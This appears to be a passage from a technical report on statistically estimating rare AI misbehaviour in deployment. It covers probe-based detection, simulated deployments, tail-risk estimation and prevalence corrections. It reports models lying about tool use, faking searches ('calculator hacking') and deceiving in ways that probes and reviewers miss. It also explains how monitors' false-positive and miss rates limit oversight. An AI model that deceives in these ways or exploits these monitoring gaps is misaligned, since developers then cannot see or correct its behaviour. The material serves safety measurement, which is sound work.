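| What the developer compares | Old model, per 100,000 | New model, per 100,000 | Conversations per group |
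|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found by a perfect detector | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 million |
| Cases confirmed by reviewing every flag | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 million |
| Unreviewed flags | 100.8 | 101.6 | 250 million |
| Mean scores | – | – | 10 billion |

Missing a fifth of the harmful conversations raises the traffic needed by only a quarter. If reviewers checked every flag, a comparison using a probe that caught 40% of cases would take 5.9 million conversations per group. Leaving the false alarms in the count raises the requirement about 85-fold, because the difference of 0.8 flags per 100,000 conversations then has to be distinguished from the chance variation in about 100 false flags.

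For unreviewed flags, lowering the FPR therefore helps more than raising the TPR. Catching every harmful conversation would reduce the requirement from 250 million to 160 million, but cutting the FPR tenfold at the same TPR would reduce it to 27 million. The strict threshold described above, with a TPR of 37% and an FPR of 0.001%, would reduce it to about 18 million, even though the probe would miss most harmful conversations.

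Comparing mean scores is the least efficient method, because every harmless conversation adds noise to the mean. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for comparing a mean score with a known baseline. Comparing two samples doubles the number of conversations:

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{d\,(\pi_2-\pi_1)}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average scores of harmful and harmless conversations, which is 3.93 for this probe under the normal model. The doubling moves the overall mean by 0.00004 standard deviations, so the developer needs about 10 billion conversations per group.

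Shihab and colleagues developed the formula to test whether benchmark questions had leaked into a model's training data. It gave unreliable sample sizes in all nine settings that passed their validity checks, because it relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate in small samples. They recommend simulating the actual test instead, which is also good advice for a developer who expects only a few confirmed cases.

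Reviewing every flag in the 2.9 million conversations per group means reading about 5,900 false flags in total, or 490 hours of work. Reviewing only a random tenth of the flags lowers the effective TPR to 8%, so the developer needs ten times as much traffic and reviewers still read the same number of flags.

The largest developers could supply 250 million conversations per group, but more traffic would not correct for a difference in the FPR between the two models. A fall of 0.0008 percentage points in the FPR would hide the doubling. Reviewing the flags removes this problem, although a difference in the TPR would still bias the comparison.

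### When errors cost less, or more

False alarms matter less when the outcome is common. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, studied a trial of 2,512 hospital patients that tested whether prompting doctors led to more conversations about the goals of a patient's care. They expected to find such a conversation in the records of 33.5% of the control group, and calculated the smallest difference between groups that the trial could detect with 80% power.

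| How the researchers identify the conversations | TPR | Specificity | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read all the records | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 5.4 points |
| People read only the passages a classifier flags | 92.6% | 100% (assumed) | 5.7 points |
| Classifier alone | 82.5% | 89.2% | 7.6 points |

The smallest detectable difference is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so relying on the classifier alone was equivalent to losing about half the patients. Reviewing its flags took 34 hours and recovered most of that loss. Reading the records without the classifier would have taken an estimated 2,000 hours or more.

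Lee and colleagues also point out that reviewing flagged passages can lower the true positive rate. A classifier may flag a patient's record because of an irrelevant passage and miss the real conversation elsewhere in it. Without review, this patient would still be counted correctly, but a reviewer who read only the flagged passage would reject the flag. The same could happen if a probe flagged one message in an agent's task and the reviewer read only that message.

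Errors can raise power in some designs. Rosenman, Friedberg and Baiocchi (2021), in *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics*, studied trials that ask people about experiences such as sexual violence, which some participants will misreport. They assumed non-differential error, meaning that each person's tendency to misreport is the same with or without the treatment. Even then, power can rise or fall as misreporting becomes more common, though they proved that it always falls if misreporting is independent of how people respond to the treatment.

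Suppose a developer gives the same million requests to an old and a new model. Ten requests lead to harm only with the old model and 20 only with the new one, so the true increase is 10. If the probe always misses harm on the first 10 requests and always catches it on the other 20, the measured increase is 20, which takes less traffic to detect. If it misses the 20 and catches the 10, harm appears to fall by 10. In both cases the probe treats a given request the same way for both models, but its TPR differs between them because they cause harm on different requests. The calculations above assume equal error rates in both groups, and under that condition errors always reduce power.

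A trial can need many more people when this condition is violated. In one example from Rosenman and colleagues, a trial needs 612 people if everyone reports accurately and at most 1,162 if 20% of people misreport independently of their response to the treatment. If misreporting can be up to 50% more common than average among people who respond in a particular way, the trial needs, in the worst case, about 7,000 people for underreporting and over 20,000 for overreporting.

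A noisy probe can also give more power than no probe. Deutsch and Katsevich (2025), in *Location Tests with Noisy Proxies for Latent Variables*, studied gene-editing experiments in which the edit works in only some cells and researchers have a noisy indicator of which ones. They calculated how much data a test saves by giving more weight to the cells where the edit probably worked. For a test that uses only flagged cases, their formula reduces to $\mathrm{TPR}^2$ divided by the flag rate.

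Suppose a developer wants to know whether harmful conversations raise some outcome, such as user complaints, above a known baseline. With the probe from the million-conversation example, the formula shows that looking only at flagged conversations takes about 635 times less traffic than averaging over all of them ($0.8^2/0.001008$). If the flags were unrelated to harm, looking only at flagged conversations would discard 99.9% of the data at random and take about 1,000 times more traffic than averaging over all of them.

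### OpenAI's simulated deployments

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the largest published attempt to measure rare misbehaviour before a model's release. The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed the last answer, and had a new model write a replacement. They then compared the rate of bad replacements with the rate of bad answers after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others.

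A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content, help with violent crime, and forms of deception such as lying about tool use. The study did not use probes, and it reports rates per 100,000 answers. The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at its results. The table shows a selection, with the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

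| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

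Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better.

The simulation was more useful when rates changed substantially. It predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time in categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests use difficult prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. In the categories these tests cover, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes correctly, compared with 7 for the tests.

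The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Chance cannot explain this, because a sample of 200,000 answers at the actual rate would contain about 70 cases. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which collecting more conversations would not have corrected. They estimate that with a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

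For several other categories, the samples were barely large enough to detect a doubling. By the formula above, detecting an increase from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 takes about 240,000 answers per group, about the size of the smaller samples. For rarer misbehaviour, chance can easily explain an apparent change. Unsafe answers about self-harm fell from about 5 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 3.7 with GPT-5.4, but the standard error of this difference is at least 1.7, which is larger than the difference itself.

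Changes in traffic add further uncertainty. For the same model, the median week-to-week variation in misbehaviour rates was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may have caused part of this variation. The sample-size formula accounts only for chance, so a developer who compares one month of an old model with one month of a new one may find a difference that the change of model did not cause.

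Williams and colleagues also searched for kinds of misbehaviour they had not thought to track. They assumed that their automated audit would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. To keep the total risk of missing any of up to ten new kinds at 5%, they allowed each a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a kind meets that limit if its prevalence is at least 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, which gives 20 expected cases. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic and concluded that none was this common.

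The rule of three would give a much lower limit of about 1 in 230,000, because it assumes a single case is enough for discovery and covers only one kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI's standard is more realistic for an audit in which the auditors don't know what they are looking for. A new behaviour with a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 would occur seven times in the sample on average, and at least ten times only about 17% of the time. The developer would need about 2 million conversations to apply the same standard at that prevalence.

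Even this limit depends on the audit catching every behaviour that occurs more than ten times, and there is little evidence that it does. The audit did find calculator hacking in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was new, but the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran that test, and it was relatively common. If the audit needed 20 occurrences instead of ten, the lowest prevalence it could detect would rise to roughly 1 in 21,000.

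Grader errors also affect the rates. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 50,000 would add 2 cases per 100,000, more than the predicted rate for extremism. Because the same grader produced the predicted and actual rates, the two could agree closely and both be wrong.

Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method. Predictions from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. This may be accurate enough to show which kinds of misbehaviour are common, but a sample that size would often contain no case of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

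### Rates too low to sample

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To estimate such low rates, researchers either make the failure more likely and then adjust the estimate to account for this, or extrapolate from cases that came close to failing.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a small language model would rank one particular token as the most likely next one, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for the bias the search introduces, with extrapolation from the distribution of the model's internal values. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. This problem is simpler than estimating harm in real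 conversations, which seldom depends on a single token, and developers cannot write down the distribution of future requests.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers. They wanted to know how often a model would give a harmful answer if it received the same request many times. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, sampled answers $x_i$ from this version, and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

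$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a language-model judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then $0.5/5{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling randomly from the original model would produce one harmful answer in every 10,000 attempts on average, compared with one in every two from the unsafe model.

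On 313 harmful requests, the method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The results also show that a single answer per request is a poor test. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts per request.

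The method requires access to the model's weights, and it works only if the unsafe version misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the original occasionally causes a kind of harm that the unsafe version almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of a problem. The direct estimates used 10,000 answers per request, so they cannot confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, and some reported values are as low as 5 in a trillion.

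These probabilities also depend on how a request is worded. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but one paraphrase raised it to 19%. A developer therefore needs estimates for many realistic requests, and Angell and colleagues say that modelling ordinary users' requests would be a valuable next step.

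At Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from a small set of requests to a much larger one. For each request, they calculated the probability $p$ that the model would produce a specific harmful output. They then studied how the highest probability grows with the number of requests $n$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large $n$ this often follows a straight line:

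$$-\log(-\log p_{\max}) \approx c + k\log n$$

The developer fits $c$ and $k$ to the ten most dangerous requests in the small set and extends the line. Suppose the highest probability is $10^{-9}$ among 100 requests and $10^{-6}$ among 1,000. The line then implies that the exponent shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast is $10^{-4}$ for 10,000 requests and about 0.2% for 100,000.

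Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the data. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

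The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test set. This was true in the experiments because the same language model wrote both. In a real deployment, one user with a new jailbreak could make the behaviour more probable than any extrapolation from old requests would suggest. Relying on only ten requests also makes the forecasts sensitive to which requests happen to be in the test set.

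Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to study extremely long or repetitive answers. They generated random prompts, kept a fixed share with the longest answers, and changed these slightly to find more prompts with answers at least as long. They repeated this until enough answers exceeded the length of interest. If the share is 10%, and 20% of answers exceed that length after three rounds, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or 1 in 5,000.

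The method needs no access to the model's weights, and Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates for ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 prompts. But their prompts are randomly sampled strings of tokens that do not resemble what users write, and the researchers say that the probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar procedure to single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It also proposes a scoring rule for comparing such estimates with the true values, since an error of 0.00001 is trivial for a common event but large for a rare one.

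The step-by-step approach needs a score that rises gradually toward the behaviour, and deception has no natural scale of this kind, unlike the length of an answer. A developer could use a probe's score instead, but the search would then move toward whatever the probe scores highly, including harmless texts that it mistakes for deception. Importance sampling is also limited by the detector's errors. Both methods reduce the number of samples a developer needs, but they leave the detector's false positive rate unchanged. If the judge wrongly labels 1 in 10,000 safe answers as harmful, the estimated probability of harm will be about 1 in 10,000 even for a model that never causes harm.

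## Estimating how often the behaviour occurs

A detector's false positives also distort the simplest estimate of prevalence, which is the share of conversations it flags. In the million-conversation example, the probe flags 0.1008% of conversations, but only 0.001% are harmful, so the flag rate is about 100 times too high. The probe would still flag 0.1% of conversations if the behaviour never occurred.

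The error in the flag rate $p$ is

$$p-\pi = \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\pi) - (1-\mathrm{TPR})\,\pi$$

False alarms raise the flag rate and misses lower it. For this probe, the two cancel out when about 0.5% of conversations are harmful. For rarer behaviour, the flag rate is higher than the true rate. If 10% of conversations were harmful, the probe would flag only 8.1%, because misses would outnumber false alarms.

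This upward bias and the shrinking of differences between groups both follow from $p = \mathrm{FPR} + J\pi$. The FPR raises every flag rate by the same amount, and multiplying by $J$ shrinks any difference in prevalence.

In practice, the bias can go in either direction. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model searched 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs of four kinds of vulnerability. Correcting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimated prevalence of all four. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for AI agents that handle transactions had the opposite problem, catching only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true figure could be between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's specificity.

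### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A developer who knows the probe's error rates can solve the formula for the flag rate to get the prevalence:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\hat p - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In the million-conversation example, it subtracts 0.1% from the flag rate of 0.1008% and divides the remaining 0.0008% by 0.799, which gives the true prevalence of 0.001%.

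In practice, the developer has to estimate all three rates. Suppose the flag rate comes from $n$ conversations, the FPR from $m_0$ harmless ones and the TPR from $m_1$ harmful ones. Each estimated rate has a variance, which affects $\hat\pi$ in proportion to the square of how strongly $\hat\pi$ depends on that rate. If the samples are independent, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

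The table shows how much each term contributes to the standard error in the million-conversation example, where the true prevalence is 10 per million.

| Estimated rate | Sample | Standard error, harmful conversations per million |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 1,000,000 conversations | 40 |
| FPR | 10,000 harmless conversations | 396 |
| TPR | 100 harmful conversations | 0.5 |

The uncertainty in the false positive rate alone is about 40 times the true prevalence. The probe should flag about 10 of the 10,000 harmless conversations. If it flags 9, the corrected prevalence is 135 per million, and if it flags 11, it is −115 per million. The estimate would be below zero about 40% of the time. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which counts scientific papers that use large AI models, had the same problem. In some groups of papers with little AI use, the expected number of false positives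 exceeded the number of papers counted.

To reduce the uncertainty from the FPR to 5 per million, the developer would need about 63 million harmless conversations. A random sample of live traffic works well for setting a threshold, but it can't be used here unless someone finds and removes the harmful conversations. Treating the whole sample as harmless raises the measured FPR by only 0.0008 percentage points, but the correction relies on exactly that difference. The measured FPR would equal the flag rate, apart from chance, so the estimated prevalence would be about zero however common the behaviour was.

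*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring false positives on web pages from before the release of GPT-3.5, when there was very little AI-written text online. Chatbot developers have no comparable period when they know nobody misused the system. In the same study, removing some of the test examples lowered one detector's measured TPR from 0.899 to 0.725, and keeping them would have made the estimated prevalence about 20% too low. When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the FPR changes the estimate far more than this.

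### Corrected scores from language-model judges

The correction has become popular again among researchers who use one language model to grade the answers of another. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its raw scores were too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for models above it. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy. With 200 human labels, the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses the same correction, and its intervals account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

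Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing human labels between correct and incorrect answers. For the probe in the million-conversation example, the rule gives a ratio of about 70 labelled harmless conversations to each harmful one. However, the rule relies on the flag rate being close to the true prevalence, and here they differ by a factor of 100. Minimising the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 7,900 to one.

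With enough human labels, a developer could also skip the judge and count the harmful cases in a random sample. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than one from human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

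For rare behaviour, human labels alone give a far more precise estimate than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Labelling 10,000 random conversations gives a standard error of 32 per million, compared with about 400 for the correction. With a TPR of 80%, the correction would be more precise only if the probe's FPR were below about 0.0006%. But neither estimate is useful here, because a sample of 10,000 contains no harmful conversation about 90% of the time.

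A developer comparing two models can't assume that correcting both with the same error rates is safe just because the judge's $J$ doesn't differ significantly between them. In the biology example from Fiedler, the correction made a wrong result worse, but there were clear warning signs because the judge was poor and its $J$ differed greatly between the two models. The correction also made the result worse in mathematics, where the judge was better and the difference in $J$ was not statistically significant. Gemma was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 4.6 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 8.9 points behind (95% interval 3.0 to 15.6).

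### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the flag rate without estimating the TPR or FPR. The developer runs the detector on all the traffic, labels a random sample, and subtracts the detector's average error in that sample:

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of labelled conversations, $\hat y_j$ is 1 if the detector flags conversation $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if the conversation is harmful; both are 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a detector flags 30% of 100,000 conversations. People label 500 of them and find 60 false alarms and 20 misses. The average error is $(60-20)/500$, or 8%, so the corrected prevalence is 22%.

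A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the detector:

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\mathrm{sample}})$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of labelled conversations that are harmful and $\hat p_{\mathrm{sample}}$ is the share that the detector flags. If the sample has fewer flags than the traffic as a whole, it probably also has too few harmful conversations, so the formula raises the estimate. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. The developer chooses the value that minimises the variance.

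In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that even the original method has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the votes (40 to 50 per pair of models) as human labels. The 90% confidence intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. Their judges were weak ($J$ of at most 0.46), and dividing by a small $J$ greatly increases the variance of Rogan-Gladen.

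For a rare behaviour, though, prediction-powered inference gains almost nothing from the probe. The table applies each method to the million-conversation example with 10,000 labelled conversations. The Rogan-Gladen row assumes an additional 100 labelled conversations that are harmful.

| Method | Standard error, harmful conversations per million |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 32 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 398 |
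| Prediction-powered inference | 318 |
| PPI++ | 32 |

The original method does badly because the number of false alarms in the labelled sample varies by chance. PPI++ avoids this by setting $\lambda$ to about 0.008, so it almost ignores the probe. A stricter threshold helps only a little. With a TPR of 37% and an FPR of 0.001%, the probe would reduce the variance of the estimate from human labels by about 10%. The main problem is that random samples contain too few harmful conversations, and neither method changes which conversations people label.

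### Assumptions about new traffic

Rogan-Gladen requires the TPR and FPR to be the same in the calibration data and the new traffic, but the prevalence can differ. Prediction-powered inference requires the average error to be the same, and that error usually changes when the prevalence does. Lee and colleagues showed this in a simulation where the true accuracy was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration data. The judge's error rates stayed constant, so Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, but prediction-powered inference did not.

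Chen and colleagues labelled a random sample of the data they were studying, so the average error in the sample equals, in expectation, the average error in the full data. A developer can do this too, but has to label a new sample for each model and each period. The Rogan-Gladen estimator lets the developer reuse old error rates, but a model update or a new topic can easily change a probe's error rates.

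*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares assuming constant error rates, as in Rogan-Gladen, with assuming that conversations with a given score are always equally likely to be harmful. Suppose flags in the million-conversation example rise from 1,008 to 1,108. If the error rates have not changed, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of prevalence rises from 10 to 135 per million. If flagged and unflagged conversations are as likely to be harmful as before, it rises only to about 11 per million. Wu and Resnick warn that assuming constant error rates exaggerates changes in the scores, while assuming a constant chance of harm at each score understates them. They also found that the choice of assumption matters less when the classifier is more accurate.

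Both estimates would be wrong if the extra flags were all false alarms, for example because more users were writing crime fiction. Reading 100 randomly chosen flags would distinguish a large increase from a small one. About 10 of them would be correct at a prevalence of 135 per million, and fewer than one if the prevalence was still close to 10 per million.

### Sampling by score

Reading flags is an efficient use of labels because they contain most of the harmful conversations. To turn the results into an estimate of prevalence, the developer also has to label some unflagged conversations and give each labelled case the right weight. If $q_i$ is the chance that conversation $i$ is chosen for labelling, the estimated number of harmful conversations is

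$$\hat T = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

A harmful conversation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 conversations, because it stands for the others that the sample missed. If every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the labels are correct, the estimate is unbiased whatever the probe's TPR and FPR, so the developer doesn't need to know either rate.

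In the million-conversation example, suppose reviewers read every flagged conversation and a random 1 in 1,000 of the 998,992 unflagged ones. They find the 8 harmful conversations that the probe flagged, but the chance that their sample includes either of the two it missed is about 0.2%. Each harmful conversation in the sample counts as 1,000, so the estimate is usually 8 and occasionally 1,008. The estimates average 10, the true number, but almost any single estimate is slightly too low or far too high.

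If reviewers find nothing harmful among the roughly 1,000 unflagged conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%, or about 3,000 missed harmful conversations per million. The probe caught 8 harmful conversations, so the total could be anywhere from 8 to about 3,000, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from missed cases. Lowering the upper limit on missed cases to 10 per million would require labelling 300,000 unflagged conversations and finding no harmful ones.

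Leaving out the unflagged conversations would hide this uncertainty without reducing it. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. The remote jobs it missed caused all of the bias in the study's estimate, and correcting its false positives removed none of that bias. Checking only the flagged advertisements would not have revealed the problem.

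Reviewing flags still makes better use of the labels. If the developer can label 10,000 conversations, labelling all 1,008 flagged ones and about 9,000 random unflagged ones gives a standard error of about 15 per million, half that of labelling 10,000 at random. The developer can also focus on the unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Under the normal model, the top 9,000 or so would include, on average, about 1.5 of the two missed conversations. But this helps only with lies that score just below the threshold. Lies that don't affect the probe's score would be spread among the other 990,000 conversations.

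### Hate crimes in Swedish police reports

Sweden's National Council for Crime Prevention counts hate crimes by having experts check the reports that police officers flag. In 2022, experts confirmed 2,695 hate crimes among about 4,800 flagged reports, but the other 1.46 million reports went unchecked. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson, 2025) estimates the total across all reports. The researchers trained a classifier on earlier reports and used its scores to choose which 2022 reports to label. They compared three methods, each with 200 labels.

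| Method | Estimated hate crimes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection proportional to the score | 6,051 | 548 |
| 100 predicted hate crimes and 100 other reports | 4,618 | 263 |
| The same split, with prediction-powered inference for the other reports | 6,193 | 1,220 |

Simple random sampling would have required about 28,000 labels to match the first method's standard error. The first method's estimate implies that police did not flag between 2,260 and 4,452 hate crimes, probably more than half of the total.

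The second method has the smallest standard error, but that figure is misleading. None of the 100 rejected reports in the sample was a hate crime, so the method estimated, with no uncertainty, that there were none among the other reports the classifier had rejected. Yet experts had already confirmed 137 hate crimes that the police flagged and the classifier rejected. The third method adds up the classifier's predicted probabilities for all rejected reports and corrects the total with the average error in the sample. Its larger standard error is more realistic.

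Waldetoft and colleagues also tested the methods on a crime with known labels, incitement against an ethnic group, which accounted for 944 of about 191,000 reports. They simulated 10,000 samples of 500 reports each. The standard error of the estimated number of cases was 102 when reports were selected in proportion to their score and 600 under simple random sampling. A few estimates were much too high because the sample included a real case with a very low score, which received a very large weight. With separate samples of predicted cases and other reports, the estimates fell into two clusters, depending on whether the sample of other reports contained a real case.

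One of the researchers did the labelling for the 2022 estimates, so the labels may be less accurate than those from the council's experts. The conditions were also much better than most developers could expect. About 0.4% of the reports were hate crimes, 400 times the prevalence in the million-conversation example, and the training data included nearly 50,000 confirmed cases.

### Policy violations on Pinterest

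Pinterest uses sampling by score to estimate the share of views that go to content violating its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that the system has run every day for over a year. Existing safety models give each item a risk score $s$. The chance of selecting an item that received $C$ views is proportional to

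$$w = C\,(s + \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps even the lowest-scoring items in the running. A language model that can process text and images then labels the sample, and the system weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. The risk score affects only which items the system labels, not how it labels them.

In three policy areas, Pinterest's sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one based on views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest could detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to another. These figures allow only for sampling error, but Dobi and colleagues say day-to-day changes often depend more on labelling decisions and shifts in topics than on sampling error. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how rare the violations are.

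In a simulation of the design where 0.5% of items were violations, including the risk score in the weights reduced the width of the confidence interval by 46% with 10,000 labels. Squaring the score reduced it by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval nearly three times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

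Another simulation used a risk score that became less accurate over time. The estimates remained unbiased, but the intervals widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration. This is a major advantage of sampling by probe score, because a model update can change a probe's error rates. A Rogan-Gladen estimate that relies on the old rates can then be badly wrong, while an estimate from sampling by score only becomes less precise.

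Errors by the labeller are harder to deal with. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% would roughly double the estimate. Pinterest normally reports uncorrected rates, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction if the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For a behaviour that occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000, that threshold would be one false positive per million conversations. When a rate rises unexpectedly, Pinterest's system labels the same items again, and experts check the violations that affect the estimate most.

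### Probes and the limits of review

The sampling methods can use any score, including a probe's, but they work best for behaviour that reviewers can recognise, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or an agent deleting files without permission. Even then, a single labelling mistake can dominate the estimate. If reviewers read 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations and wrongly label one as harmful, that mistake adds 1,000 conversations to the estimated number of harmful ones. A second reviewer should check every harmful label among the unflagged conversations.

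Reviewers also tend to miss more cases when the behaviour is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) studies this on a platform where people label medical data, and recommends adjusting the share of positive cases among the examples on which labellers receive feedback. A developer could similarly add known harmful conversations to the review queue, which would also measure how many of them reviewers miss. But this would only measure how well reviewers recognise kinds of harm that the developer already has examples of.

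Deception is harder to count because reviewers often cannot tell from the text whether a model believed what it said. Sampling by score then estimates how often reviewers think a model is lying, which may be very different from how often it lies. Suppose a probe flags some of a million conversations, and reviewers confirm 8 lies among them. If the probe catches 80% of lies and reviewers recognise all of those, the estimate is 10 lies per million conversations. If the probe catches only 20% of the lies that models tell spontaneously, the estimate rises to 40, and if reviewers also recognise only half of the lies they read, it rises to 80.

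Labelling more unflagged conversations would help measure the probe's misses, but only for lies that reviewers can recognise. The developer could instead estimate the true positive rate of the probe and the reviewers using models that researchers trained or instructed to lie. That estimate would be accurate only if the deployed model's lies are equally easy to detect, which the developer cannot check by taking a larger sample.
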